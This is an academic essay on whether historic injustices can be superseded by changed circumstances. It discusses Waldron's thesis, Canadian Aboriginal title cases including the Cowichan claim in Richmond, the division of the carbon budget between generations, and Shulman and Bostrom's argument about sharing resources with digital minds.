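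A nineteenth-century imperialist could have made a very similar argument. The British government of 1840 had courts, a treasury and a navy, and could do many things that no chief could. If a gap in capacity is a reason not to return power to the weaker government now, it seems it was also a reason to give power to the stronger one then. Waldron denies that his argument would have justified the original imposition, even if the gap was large. Meyer and Waligore ask how he can then use a present gap to oppose returning power.

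He cannot do so if all that matters is the difference between what the two governments can do. His best reply is probably to measure each government against what the residents rely on government for. Suppose that in 1840 the people of an island rely on their chiefs to settle disputes, manage the fishery and organise defence, and the chiefs do all three. An empire could provide ten services. Today the islanders and the settlers' descendants rely on the state for all ten, including hospitals and pensions, and a tribal council could provide four.

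A simple comparison would favour the empire more strongly in 1840, when the gap between the two governments was seven functions, than now, when it is six. But leaving the chiefs in power in 1840 would have deprived nobody of a government service they relied on, whereas transferring everything to the council tomorrow would take away six services people have built their lives around. On this reading, the present gap counts because a sudden transfer would do harm, and a coloniser who merely offers something better cannot cite such harm. This reading also fits Waldron's view that established arrangements over land should be disturbed only with caution, and in 1840 that caution protected the chiefs.

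This reply lets Waldron hold both positions consistently, but it gives existing states less than he seems to want. The six missing services are a reason to keep those six running. They do not show that the state must keep control of the fishery, which the council can manage, or that the council could not pay the state to run the hospitals. Many small independent countries use another country's currency or send patients abroad for difficult operations, and are still considered sovereign. The council may also be weak because the colonial state took its revenue and dismantled its institutions. If so, the state can narrow the gap by funding the council and handing over powers as the council becomes able to use them. A state that refuses to do this cannot fairly keep citing the council's weakness.

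It also matters who relies on the state's services. Indigenous people often had little say in what the modern state became, and its services may work badly for them. Murdock argues that many American institutions were founded to oppress Indigenous and Black people and still fail them, citing police forces that began as slave patrols. If a tribe's members get little from the state's police or schools, they would lose little by running their own. The reply would then justify continuing the state's services for other residents, but not its policing and teaching of the tribe.

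Waldron faces a harder case if the original government was failing its people. Suppose the chiefs could not stop a famine and the empire could. The chiefs' rule would then have fallen short in 1840 by the islanders' own standards, and it would be odd to deny that this mattered morally. Waldron could accept that the islanders had a claim to food and that outsiders had a duty to bring it, perhaps even if the chiefs objected. But delivering grain does not require a change of sovereign, and any emergency powers needed for the relief effort would end with the famine. The British would have needed the islanders' agreement to stay on as rulers afterwards.

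## Canada's legal power to override Aboriginal title

Vattel let colonists decide how much land a tribe needed. Modern Canadian law also allows the wider society's purposes to override an Indigenous people's right to its land, but only a government can invoke them, and it has to persuade a court that its reasons are good enough. The government can override the rights of people who have wronged nobody, so the law comes much closer than Waldron's thesis to permitting a new taking.

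### What Aboriginal title is

Aboriginal title is a people's right to the exclusive use and occupation of land it occupied when the Crown asserted sovereignty (1846 in British Columbia). The whole community holds the title and can surrender it only to the Crown. Section 35 of the constitution has protected it since 1982. It matters most in British Columbia, where the Crown signed few treaties, so most of the province is open to claims.

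Christie explains that for more than a century, Canadian courts saw Indigenous interests in land as only a weak personal right of use that the Crown had granted in 1763. That began to change in 1973. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), hereditary chiefs of the Gitxsan and Wet'suwet'en claimed 58,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Nova Scotia. The Court ordered a new trial instead of deciding the claim, but it explained what Aboriginal title includes and when a government may infringe it. It also limited what title holders may do with their land, so a people whose title rests on using land for hunting may not strip-mine it.

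In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v. British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada declared for the first time that a people held Aboriginal title, over about 1,750 square kilometres in the province's interior. The Tsilhqot'in had moved with the seasons, and the Court held that regular use of a territory for hunting and fishing could count as occupying it if the people using it also controlled it. Vattel had said that peoples who moved in this way did not truly possess their land.

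### Purposes that may justify infringement

The purposes listed in *Delgamuukw* include farming, forestry, mining, hydroelectric power, the general economic development of British Columbia's interior, the protection of the environment or endangered species, and the building of infrastructure. They also include the "settlement of foreign populations" to support these aims.

Several of these purposes resemble the better-use argument, and settlement is what originally dispossessed Indigenous peoples. But a listed purpose only makes a project eligible for justification, and the government must still show that the particular project is justified.

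Under the test in *Tsilhqot'in*, a government that wants to use title land without the holders' consent must have consulted them and accommodated their interests. It must also have a compelling and substantial objective and act consistently with the Crown's fiduciary duty, a duty like a trustee's to look after someone else's interests. Mondaq's *Aboriginal Law Update* divides part of this duty into rational connection, minimal impairment and proportionality of impact.

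Suppose a province wants to generate electricity by damming a river on title land. One design floods 60 square kilometres, including the best salmon-spawning grounds. Another floods 15, avoids the spawning grounds and produces almost as much electricity at a slightly higher cost.

The province must first talk to the title holders and take their concerns seriously, which may mean changing the design. If they still refuse, the province has to show that the electricity serves a compelling public purpose and that producing it requires flooding the land. The larger reservoir would probably fail the minimal impairment requirement, because the smaller one would serve nearly the same purpose. Even the smaller one would fail on proportionality if the harm to the title holders outweighed the benefit of the electricity.

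The Court added a limit that no public benefit can outweigh. Because title belongs to future generations as well as the present one, an infringement is not justified if it would "substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land". This limit makes the law more coherent. *Delgamuukw* listed mining among the purposes that might justify infringement, but barred title holders from strip-mining their own hunting grounds. Since 2014, a government that wants a mine has also had to respect the interests of the title holders' descendants.

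The objective must also further reconciliation between Indigenous peoples and the rest of Canada, and courts must consider it from the Aboriginal perspective as well as the public's. Pentland (2021) wants courts to develop this requirement, and argues that the current doctrine is inconsistent and protects Aboriginal rights too weakly.

In the Tsilhqot'in case, the province defended its logging plans by arguing that logging would bring economic benefits and stop an infestation of mountain pine beetles. The trial judge had found no evidence for either claim, and the logging would not have been economically viable. The Supreme Court therefore held that the province had not justified the infringement. So a government cannot justify an infringement simply by naming economic development as its purpose. The case is less informative about a profitable mine, where the government's evidence would be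 much stronger.

The Court also warned that if the Crown starts a project without consent before a people has proved its title, the Crown may have to cancel the project once title is established. This reduces the moral hazard that worries critics of supersession, since a government cannot count on keeping a dam just because it has built one.

### What the government must pay

*Delgamuukw* holds that a government ordinarily owes fair compensation when it infringes Aboriginal title. The amount depends on the nature of the title, the severity of the infringement, and how far the government has accommodated the title holders' interests. If an infringement is unjustified, the title holders can seek the usual legal remedies for interference with land, which courts may adapt to the special nature of Aboriginal title.

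The Court gave no formula for fair compensation, and none is obvious. In the reservoir example, the 15 square kilometres of remote forest might have a low market value, while the electricity is worth a great deal. Paying market value could leave nearly all the gain with the province, whereas a share of the revenue would benefit the title holders for as long as the dam operates. Neither payment would replace a burial ground flooded by the reservoir. Where people live on the land, Stilz's account of occupancy rights also implies that money alone would not make it acceptable to move them.

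### Comparing infringement with supersession

Waldron's thesis does not specify who decides that an injustice has been superseded, and on his account supersession can happen without anyone deciding it. Under the Canadian test, a government has to state what it wants and why, consult the people affected, keep the interference small, and pay compensation. A mining company cannot go through this process by itself. It has to persuade a government to act, and the government has to defend the decision in court.

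Compensation also has a different basis. In Waldron's account, compensation is for the earlier wrong, whereas a Canadian government owes compensation for what it takes now, even if it has done no wrong.

These safeguards restrain governments but do not give them a reason to take land. A government could consult for ten years and pay generously, and its purpose might still be too trivial to justify even a small taking. Anyone who uses the Canadian rule to defend a new taking elsewhere therefore still has to show that the purpose is important enough.

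Justified infringement can look like partial supersession, because the title holders lose some of their claims and keep the rest. The comparison works best for projects that already exist. Suppose the Crown wrongly built a railway across title land in 1900, and several towns now depend on it for food and fuel. A court might find that running the railway is justified today although building it was not. The title holders would keep their title and could claim compensation for the original wrong, but they could not remove the track. If the towns later got a road, the case for keeping the railway would weaken, so the supersession would be dormant as well as partial.

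The comparison is misleading for a new project such as the dam, because there is no past injustice to supersede. The duty to pay also suggests that the government has overridden a full right, as in the case of the ship at the dock, rather than that circumstances have reduced the title, as Waldron says of the waterhole in the drought.

### Who decides which changes matter

Christie thinks this whole debate takes place on one side's terms. He argues that most Indigenous societies in Canada understand their ties to land through responsibilities to one another and to the natural world, and that these responsibilities differ from people to people. Canadian courts turn all of them into one standard property right. Indigenous communities then become "stake-holders", whose interests the state balances against everyone else's before deciding what happens to the land.

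He applies the same criticism to the way philosophers choose which changes count towards supersession. Suppose a people's own law requires them to look after a river, even if others occupy the banks. Under that law, the growth of a city beside the river may make the duty more urgent. A philosopher who counts only the city's need for land has dismissed the people's law without arguing against it.

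Canadian law also complicates the idea of a past injustice. Christie says that *Delgamuukw* rewrote legal history, because the Court held that Aboriginal title had existed since the Crown asserted sovereignty, although earlier courts had refused to recognise it. On this account, the Crown drove Aboriginal people off land they still legally owned, and letting them return would only bring practice into line with the law. A defender of supersession can reply that their rights may have weakened in the meantime. Christie sees a deadlock between these arguments but does not try to resolve it, because both are made within the settlers' legal system.

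He also wonders whether the Supreme Court meant to tame Indigenous claims all along. He offers no direct evidence of this, but his argument does not need it, because the effect is the same if well-meaning judges apply the only law they know.

In *Sovereignty's Alchemy*, Borrows (1999) makes a related criticism of *Delgamuukw*. He thinks the decision improved the protection of Aboriginal title but accepted the Crown's sovereignty without reflection. A court is a better judge than a colonist who wants the land for himself, but it is still a Canadian court applying a constitution that Indigenous peoples did not write, in cases where the Crown is a party.

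Christie allows that supersession might be a useful idea among people who share the same basic understanding of law and justice, but he thinks nobody should use it between Indigenous peoples and the Canadian state. Waldron conceded in his 2022 reply that his account was thin and that Indigenous understandings of land should complement it. That probably wouldn't satisfy Christie, because someone would still have to decide how much weight those understandings get. Letting Indigenous peoples and the state negotiate the answer, each under its own legal order, would be a bigger concession. Where they cannot agree, though, people still need to know who may use a river next year, so Christie's objection is stronger against settling the matter unilaterally than against considering changed circumstances at all.

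### The same property rules for everyone

Burke Hendrix, a political theorist, accepts the supersession thesis in the abstract but doubts that it should count for much in public disputes over Indigenous land. In countries such as Canada and the United States, owners generally keep land they bought or inherited, even if the result is very unequal and circumstances have changed. A rancher, for example, does not have to prove that he still needs the 5,000 acres his grandfather bought. Hendrix argues that as long as these rules apply, Indigenous peoples may rely on them too, even if their own ideal of landholding is different.

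Waldron acknowledges that the legal and political system often leaves Indigenous claimants little choice but to argue this way. The argument shows that a society cannot fairly enforce strict property rules for a rancher and then appeal to changed circumstances when a First Nation asks for its land, though it does not show that those rules are just. Reibold's condition that people must be making an honest attempt at justice has much the same effect.

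Equal treatment would still allow some infringements of Aboriginal title. Governments can compel the rancher to sell land for a highway, and his title lacks the constitutional protection that Aboriginal title has. But Hendrix's argument counts against a standard that lets governments take Aboriginal title land for purposes they would consider too weak to justify taking the rancher's land.

### The Cowichan claim in Richmond

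Most of the land in the Tsilhqot'in case was remote, but *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* concerns land in Richmond, a city next to Vancouver, that now has houses, farms and warehouses on it. In 2014 the Cowichan Tribes and three other First Nations sued Canada, British Columbia and the city over the site of their village of Tl'uqtinus on the Fraser River. They claimed about 1,846 acres and fishing rights in the river, according to Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*. The trial lasted 513 days, and the judgment of August 2025 is 863 pages long.

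According to Osler's *Aboriginal title and private property*, the Cowichan asked for a declaration of Aboriginal title over the whole area, and another that the Crown had infringed that title without justification by granting the land to private owners. They also challenged the titles that governments and public bodies held, but they did not sue private landowners or ask the court to cancel private titles.

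Justice Barbara Young of the British Columbia Supreme Court found that the Cowichan Tribes had Aboriginal title to about 750 acres (Depner, 2025). Her ruling affects parts of the claim differently.

| Land in the claim | What the judge decided | Position of the present holders |
|---|---|---|
| Land of Canada and the city within the 750 acres | The government titles are defective and invalid | They stand to lose the land to the Cowichan |
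| Private land within the 750 acres | The Crown's grants infringed Cowichan title without justification | They keep their titles, but the Cowichan have title too |
| The remaining 1,100 acres or so | The Cowichan did not prove title | Their titles are unaffected, unless an appeal court disagrees |

Young suspended her declaration for 18 months, until February 2027, to allow time for the necessary arrangements. OKT Law's *The Historic Cowichan Decision* (2025) describes the ruling as the first in Canada to declare Aboriginal title over land that others hold in fee simple, the ordinary form of private ownership.

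Christie wrote that Aboriginal title posed no real threat to established property interests, since only one remote area was under such title in 2019 and the state controlled what happened next. His claim is weaker now that a court has found that governments in a large urban area hold some of their land under invalid titles. The state still has a good deal of control, though, through the suspension and the appeals.

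Young's approach is almost the reverse of Waldron's. She treated the Cowichan's title as having survived since 1846, while a city grew up around their village. The changed circumstances matter mainly for the remedy. Waldron objects to holding a right constant in this way, but it has the practical advantage of letting the Cowichan negotiate as owners over each use of the land. A finding of full supersession would leave them only a claim for past wrongs.

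### Private owners and the appeals

The ruling does not settle how two titles to the same house work in practice. According to CFJC Today, Young held that Aboriginal title is a "senior interest" compared with fee simple, and that the provincial law making registered titles indefeasible does not apply to it. She also held that the province must negotiate in good faith with the Cowichan on reconciling their title with private ownership. Lawyers for the First Nations have said the ruling would affect private properties only when their owners sell them, but Global News notes that the effect on future sales is unclear. Homeowners may therefore be safe from eviction but still struggle to find a buyer or get a mortgage.

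The owners also had no part in the trial. At a public meeting in Richmond in October 2025, some complained that nobody had warned them early enough. Montrose Properties, the largest landowner, asked Young to reopen the case so it could take part. She refused in mid-2026 and called the attempt an abuse of process (Gupta, 2026, *First Nation chief says landowner waited too long*). The law requires governments to consult title holders before they infringe Aboriginal title, and it seems only fair that private owners also get a hearing before anyone decides what their titles are worth.

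Canada appealed four of Young's six findings in September 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, and is still defending the private titles. British Columbia and the Musqueam Indian Band, another First Nation, are also appealing. The Musqueam consider the land part of their territory and say they are not seeking anyone's private property.

In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal in a separate New Brunswick case. Lethbridge News Now's *Ruling against Aboriginal title on private land is allowed to stand* (2026) reports that this leaves in place a ruling that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over private land. British Columbia's attorney general at the time said the decision would help the province's appeal. It may, but the New Brunswick ruling does not bind British Columbia's courts, and the Supreme Court does not endorse a judgment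 by declining to review it.

By early December 2026, no decision on the Cowichan appeals had been reported. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear another British Columbia title case, about roughly 200 square kilometres of Nootka Island, according to The Canadian Press' *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal* (2026). The province's new Conservative government plans to repeal the provincial Indigenous rights act. Its attorney general accepts that repeal would not change the province's constitutional obligations, so it would not remove Aboriginal title.

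If Young's ruling survives, the case for protecting private owners is strongest where people have made their homes. As with the New Zealand farms, the Crown created the titles these owners relied on, so it should compensate the Cowichan for leaving families in place, or the families if their houses lose value.

That reasoning protects Montrose much less. The company owns about 120 hectares of industrial land, roughly 40 per cent of the title area, and tenants such as Canadian Tire and Coca-Cola use its buildings as distribution centres. Montrose may have a good claim against the Crown for any money it loses, but nobody lives in the warehouses. The people who work there need them to stay open, which does not depend on who the landlord is.

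## Using up the carbon budget of people not yet born

In the land disputes, people were already living on the land or using it when others took it. Truccone-Borgogno, a philosopher at the University of Graz, asks whether people can lose part of their claim to a resource before they are born, in this case the earth's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. He argues that if industrialized countries use too much of this capacity, their descendants may later be allowed to use some of the share that belonged to people in developing countries.

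### Three hundred units

People could keep emitting carbon dioxide, and heating the planet, until they ran out of fuel. The limit on emissions is therefore a moral one, unlike the limit on a waterhole, which runs dry. Truccone-Borgogno sets the emissions limit at the level that gives future people a good chance of meeting their basic needs, which he takes to mean keeping warming to between 1.5 and 2°C. The carbon budget is the total that everyone, now and later, can emit without exceeding that warming.

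He then imagines two groups of equal size, the North (industrialized countries) and the South (developing countries), each with a past, a present and a future generation. The budget is 300 units, and each generation of each group requires 25 units to meet its basic needs. Because these people are alike in every way that matters, he sees no reason to give some more than others, so each generation of each group is entitled to 50 units.

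| Generation | The North uses | The South uses | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Present | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Future | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The past North uses twice its share of 50 units. The present generations each use 50, which leaves 50 for two future groups that should have had 100 between them. The future South could say that it was always entitled to 50 units. But if it used them all, the future North could not meet its basic needs. Truccone-Borgogno concludes that the future South no longer has a right to all 50, and that the future North may use 25 of them.

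One objection is that people caused this shortage, whereas a drought dried up the waterholes. Truccone-Borgogno replies that the past North did not cause it alone, since the innocent generations also used up units. This reply is weak because the budget already allowed each of those generations 50 units, and the 50 missing units are exactly the past North's excess. He has a better answer in Waldron's story of the raiders' infants, who were as innocent of the raid as the future North is of the overuse.

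### How an unborn person's right can lapse

Waldron uses the word "supersession" only where there has been an injustice. Truccone-Borgogno also uses it in what he calls a weak sense, for any case where people lose a right because circumstances have changed, even if no one had violated that right. In this sense, the drought superseded even the honest Gs' right to keep others away from their waterhole.

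He sets three conditions. The holders must lose the right involuntarily and through no wrongdoing of their own, a new right must replace it, and changed circumstances must explain both the loss and the replacement. In his examples, the new right comes from a basic need that the newcomers cannot meet while respecting the old right. If the future North merely wanted more flights, his argument would give it no claim to the South's units.

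The idea that a right can shrink in this way draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person has a right when their interest is a good enough reason to put others under a duty. Whether it is good enough depends partly on how much the duty would burden those others. When the South's exclusive use of 50 units would leave the North unable to meet its basic needs, the South's interest no longer justifies a duty on the North not to use those units.

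It is less obvious that people who do not yet exist can have rights that others could take away. Some philosophers think a right-holder must be able to demand or waive what others owe, which the unborn cannot do. Truccone-Borgogno uses the rival theory, on which having an interest is enough, and considers two versions of it. On the non-concessional view, future people's rights exist already. On the concessional view, people have rights only once they exist, but the rights they will have can impose duties on others now.

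If future people have rights before they are born, the future South had a right to 50 units during the past North's lifetime and later lost it. If their rights begin only at birth, the future South never had a right to 50 units, because only 50 are left when it comes into existence and the North needs half of them. Truccone-Borgogno calls this a supersession-like effect. Both views end with 25 units each, but they have very different consequences for the people using up the budget.

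### Whether the argument licenses overuse now

On the non-concessional view, the supersession thesis clearly does not license the past North's overuse. The future South's right to 50 units already exists while the past North is burning its 100, so the overuse violates that right. The right may lapse later, but, as with the settlements, that prospect gives nobody a reason to go ahead with the overuse.

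The concessional view is more troubling. Truccone-Borgogno admits that a duty to leave the 50 units alone is harder to justify if a right to them never comes into existence. He adds that people would then have a perverse incentive to carry on as usual, since this would prevent the right from arising. This moral hazard is worse than the one in the West Bank, because settlers who succeed there have still violated somebody's rights, while successful overusers could say that the right they were supposed to respect had never existed.

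Even so, the future groups will have a right to meet their basic needs, so earlier generations have to leave them at least 50 units. The concessional view fails to protect the other 50 that they should have had. In a note, Truccone-Borgogno says he does not deny that present actions can damage future people's interests, but he does not explain how this would restore the missing duty.

A better reply separates a claim to what is left from a claim about how much earlier people should have left. Once there are only 50 units, the South cannot fairly demand all of them. But earlier generations may still have been wrong to leave only 50, since if they had left 100, each group could have had its full share. Suppose a trustee spends half of a child's fund before the child is born. The trustee has cheated the child, even though the child cannot have a right to money that is gone. If this is right,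 present people have a duty not to overuse the budget on either view.

### What the present generation could do

The present North knows what its predecessors did but still thinks it may use 50 units. It argues that 50 was its original share, that halving its predecessors' consumption is enough of a sacrifice, and that future people will still be able to meet their basic needs. Truccone-Borgogno calls these claims contentious.

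If the present North lived on 25 units, 75 would be left, enough for the future South to have its full 50 and the future North the 25 it needs. The past overuse would then come entirely out of the North's own 150 units, and no one would fall below basic need. So the South loses half its share only because the present North insists on its original share. If the present North used 75, only 25 would be left for two groups that each need 25, and nothing in the argument determines which group should go without.

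Truccone-Borgogno (2022), in *Climate Justice and the Duty of Restitution*, supports a stricter standard for people alive now. He argues that members of developed countries must let members of developing countries have a larger share of the remaining budget than they would get if past emissions did not count. He relies on the law of unjust enrichment, which can require people to give up a gain they made at someone else's expense, even if they did nothing wrong. He then considers three defences, all based on changed circumstances.

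One objection is that developed countries have already consumed many of the benefits of their emissions. In law, someone who receives £1,000 by mistake and spends £200 of it on a party they would not otherwise have held may have to return only £800. Developed countries could say that they, too, innocently used up benefits before 1990. Truccone-Borgogno answers that these countries would have used up the benefits anyway, since they kept emitting once they knew the effects. He also points out that by February 2021 they had bought more than half of all Covid-19 vaccine doses, although they had only 16 per cent of the world's population. His answer is a guess, but the record since 1990 makes it reasonable.

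Another defence is that developed countries can't send a railway network abroad, so they would have to give up something different from what they gained. He compares them to someone who pays a phone bill with £100 received by mistake and so still has £100 of their own. A country that built its railways with other people's emissions could save its own for something else. He calls the remedy restitution, but it is closer to compensation because it replaces the lost emissions with a substitute.

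Finally, people in developed countries have planned their lives around high emissions. Truccone-Borgogno thinks some of their expectations deserve protection, but only by their own governments, which encouraged those expectations. Developing countries had no part in creating them and should not have to bear the burden of protecting them.

Paying this debt would not necessarily help the unborn. Suppose the present North cuts its use to 25 units and the present South uses the 25 that the North gives up. There are still only 50 units left, and the future South loses as much as before. Living people in poor countries and their descendants have competing claims to the same units, and a debt to the South as a group does not settle how its generations should divide the payment.

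### Needs that a country could meet in another way

The future North's claim depends on having no other way to meet its needs. Truccone-Borgogno cites a 2017 study in which Jacobson and colleagues found that 139 countries could technically meet 80 per cent of their energy demand without fossil fuels by 2030, and all of it by 2050. If the North did this, it would not need the South's units. But he argues that the change must also be politically feasible or likely, and cites the United States' wavering over the Paris climate agreement as a reason for doubt. He claims only that the South's right will shrink if business continues as usual.

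Political reluctance is a poor reason to reduce someone else's right, even if it may be a good reason to predict a shortage. If the future North could build wind farms but refuses, it could end its need for the South's units by building them. As with settlers who could still go home, a country should not be able to rely on circumstances it can undo. A child born in a house with a gas boiler is in a different position, because a country cannot replace all its boilers and power stations in a year. That might justify using some of the South's units during the changeover.

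Truccone-Borgogno says the supersession could then be dormant, with the South's right returning once cleaner energy is available. But unlike a waterhole, which refills when it rains, a unit of the budget is gone once someone has burned the fuel. If the budget is empty, the revived right is worth little unless the North pays for what it used or restores it. He sets aside the possibility of adding new carbon sinks. If the North could remove enough carbon dioxide from the air to replace the units it had taken, it would have much less excuse for keeping the South's.

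The future North may also be rich because its ancestors' emissions helped produce its hospitals, roads and schools. Truccone-Borgogno replies that such benefits may create a duty to compensate developing countries, for example by helping them adapt to climate change. But he thinks the benefits do not remove the North's need to emit, since almost everything people do still causes emissions. He adds that some past emissions, such as those from wasteful production in communist Eastern Europe, left later generations no better off.

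A rich North could, however, offer to buy the 25 units. The South needs only 25 of the 50, so it could sell the rest and keep both its right and the proceeds. If the South would sell at a fair price, the North could meet its needs without taking anything. The argument from need would then apply only if the North could not pay or the South refused any reasonable offer. Later compensation might equal the sale price, but the South would have to trust the North to pay it.

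In *Climate Ethics, Affirmative Action, and Unjust Enrichment* (2017), Heyd argues that present people, who know the risks of pollution, owe developing countries compensation. He argues that future people should first settle the historical accounts, then share the remaining burdens according to distributive justice. This order suits a rich North better than a poor one, whose people might need the energy before they could pay.

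### Where the shares come from

Ngāi Tahu were living on the land that the Crown acquired, so identifying what they lost requires no theory of fair shares. Future people in the South have never held any part of the carbon budget, so their claim depends entirely on a baseline, the share they should have had. The charge that the North took too much depends on the same baseline.

The equal baseline is reasonable for an example in which everyone has the same needs, but it depends on how many people will be born. If the two future groups were each twice as large, an equal share for a group of the original size would fall from 50 units to 37.5, and the past South, which used 50, would also have overused the budget. The baseline also depends on the temperature target. In 2019 people in sub-Saharan Africa emitted about 1.6 tonnes each on average, which was roughly 50% more than an equal share under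 a 1.5°C limit but about half of an equal share under a 2°C limit.

Some philosophers would leave past emissions out of the calculation. According to *Climate Justice and the Moral Relevance of the Past*, Axel Gosseries thinks it is a mistake to tie living people's responsibilities to what dead people emitted, and would focus on distributing burdens and benefits fairly. On that approach, the two future groups might divide the last 50 units equally. Each would get 25, as in Truccone-Borgogno's argument, but no one would have lost a right.

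The two approaches agree here only because 50 is twice 25. If 60 units were left, an equal division would give each group 30, while need alone would entitle the North to 25 and leave 35 for the South. Truccone-Borgogno allows for this as a case of partial supersession, like the larger ration the Gs might keep in the drought.

The argument also requires a measure of basic need, which Truccone-Borgogno leaves for others to work out. In New Zealand, it was enough to say that millions of people could not leave. With the carbon budget, every unit that counts as a need of the North leaves one less for the South. If the North counted car commuting and put its needs at 40 units, only 10 would be left for the South, which needs 25. If both groups used that standard, they would need 80 units, but only 50 would be available.

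In a thesis on sharing the costs of climate change, McLaughlin argues from basic need that subsistence emissions should be exempt when the carbon budget is scarce. This exemption would mostly protect people who emit very little. Truccone-Borgogno's argument extends similar protection to the descendants of the heaviest emitters, so it is very important to measure both groups' needs by the same standard.

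In *The Temporal Dimension of Justice*, which he published under a shorter surname, Truccone (2024) discusses moral hazard and duties of restitution, and argues that the demands of repair and fair distribution can be reconciled. His carbon example supports that view if people act early enough. While 150 units remain, the North can make up for its past overuse and still meet its needs, but once only 50 remain, it cannot do both from the budget alone.

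## The argument that humans should give up resources to digital minds

Truccone-Borgogno could divide the carbon budget into equal shares because everyone in his example needs the same amount. But digital minds might benefit far more from each unit of resources than people do. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They argue that engineers will probably be able to build such beings one day.

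The idea comes from Nozick, who used it against utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about as much total well-being as possible. He imagined "utility monsters" who gain so much more than others lose that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to them. Shulman and Bostrom drop the word "monster" because it could insult someone with an extraordinarily good life.

The argument works only if digital minds matter morally. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and note that on some theories a being can matter without consciousness. They also discuss super-patients, whose higher moral status would make their interests count for more than a human's. Philosophers disagree about whether any being could have higher moral status than a human, so the argument relies mainly on super-beneficiaries, whose claims require only moral status equal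 to a human's.

### How a digital mind could gain more

Digital minds would probably cost much less to sustain than humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask what would follow if the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for each month of human life. The figures are illustrative, but Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect a large gap, such as the falling cost of computer hardware and the low price of virtual housing relative to real housing.

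The ratio counts only months of life, but a digital mind's months might also be better than a human's. Evolution shaped human feelings to spread genes. Staying in a fire can end a person's chances of having children within moments, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so the worst pains may be more intense than the best pleasures. Boredom and tolerance also weaken pleasures. Designers of digital minds could leave these limits out. If each digital month were five times as good as a human one, the ratio would be 600 to 1.

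Digital minds can also multiply very quickly, because software can be copied wherever there is hardware to run it. Copying means that the demand for energy never runs out, though it does not raise the benefit per unit of energy. Speed also adds to demand. Digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people, but doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice as much hardware. A rich digital mind could therefore keep buying more subjective time long after a rich human had run out of useful things to buy.

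Shulman and Bostrom want their conclusion to hold on most theories of well-being. If a good life consists in knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of each. If it consists in getting what one wants, designers could build minds with desires that are easy to satisfy, such as a desire for at least fourteen stars to exist. They could also build minds with very strong desires, but there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of different beings' desires. Unless human-sized minds happen to produce the most well-being from a given amount of resources, much smaller or much larger ones would produce more.

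Some of these routes give better reasons to give up resources than others. A mind that wants only fourteen stars already has them, and needs only electricity from others to keep running. The difference in living costs is more persuasive, because it matters on almost any view that gives digital minds some moral weight.

### Making such minds and meeting them

Shulman and Bostrom separate the question of whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to treat them once they exist. People who think it important to create good new lives will see a future full of super-beneficiaries as a huge opportunity. Others hold a person-affecting view, on which morality is about benefiting people who exist and gives no reason to create more happy people. On a strict version, nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries, and people have a duty not to create them if doing so would harm those already alive.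 But the strict version also implies no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, so most people reject it.

Nicholas Agar argued against creating such beings in *Humanity's End* (2010). As Shulman and Bostrom summarise his case, "posthumans" with greater moral status, power or capacity for well-being could have a dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans might have to hand over everything. He concludes that humans, at least, have a moral reason to oppose creating them. This is sensible advice before the beings exist, but Agar largely concedes that their claim would be strong once they did, so his argument would be little help to people whose neighbours had already built them.

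Once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism gives a drastic answer. If a unit of energy buys one month of human life or 120 months of equally good digital life, moving it to the digital minds is a gain of 119 months. The same is true of the next unit, and of the last one keeping a human alive. Shulman and Bostrom accept that on this view, if everyone complied, humans should transfer everything and perish unless they were still useful. (Locke's comparison of American acres with Devonshire ones was similar, but he counted produce.)

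Deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would do the most good, can resist the utilitarian argument. Many of them hold that giving away one's own possessions is generous but not required, and that it is wrong to redistribute other people's possessions, even for someone who finds the argument convincing.

This protects people from seizure, but Shulman and Bostrom think that more ordinary principles could still leave them with very little. Suppose a country pays each of its 10 million people a basic income of £12,000 a year, just enough to live on, for a total of £120 billion. Then 990 million digital minds arrive with an equal claim, and the budget stays the same. Everyone now gets £120. If living costs follow the 120-to-1 ratio, a digital mind needs only £100 a year and has £20 to spare, while a human with no other income starves. And if each mind has one vote, the newcomers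 have 99 per cent of the votes and can rewrite the law of property.

To avoid this, a government would have to favour humans or limit how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom are wary of favouring humans, because people have defended racial oppression in similar terms. A government could say that it owes more to members of its own community, just as states now spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. But that community might include digital minds who work in its factories and offices.

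They are more comfortable with limits on reproduction. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would presumably restrict the practice, or require parents to set aside money for each child's needs first. Anyone who copied themselves might have to share a single vote with the copies. A rule that people would accept for themselves in that situation is not obviously unfair to digital minds.

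### A split of 99.99 to 0.01

Shulman and Bostrom recommend neither of the extremes. They compare three policies and argue for making the third more likely.

| Policy | Share for humans | Share for super-beneficiaries | For someone who wants the most total well-being | From an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | Very poor | The best |
| B | 0% | 100% | The best | Very poor |
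| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as B | Perhaps 90% as good as A, or better |

Policy C does nearly as well as each side's favourite, so anyone unsure which moral theory is right loses little by choosing it. It also gives both sides less reason to fight. Human support for C depends on digital minds making the world enormously richer. If total resources grow a millionfold, humanity's 0.01 per cent share is a hundred times what it has today. If they grow only a thousandfold, that share is a tenth of what it has today. Humans would have to give up some of what they already hold if resources grew less than 10,000-fold.

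Most of the resources for that growth are in space. Just 0.01 per cent of the sun's output is over 200,000 times the sunlight that reaches the earth. If digital minds could use the rest of the sun's output, humans could keep the whole planet without coming near their limit. In a later paper, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) add that people who count total well-being do not care where it occurs, so they might be content with resources in distant galaxies.

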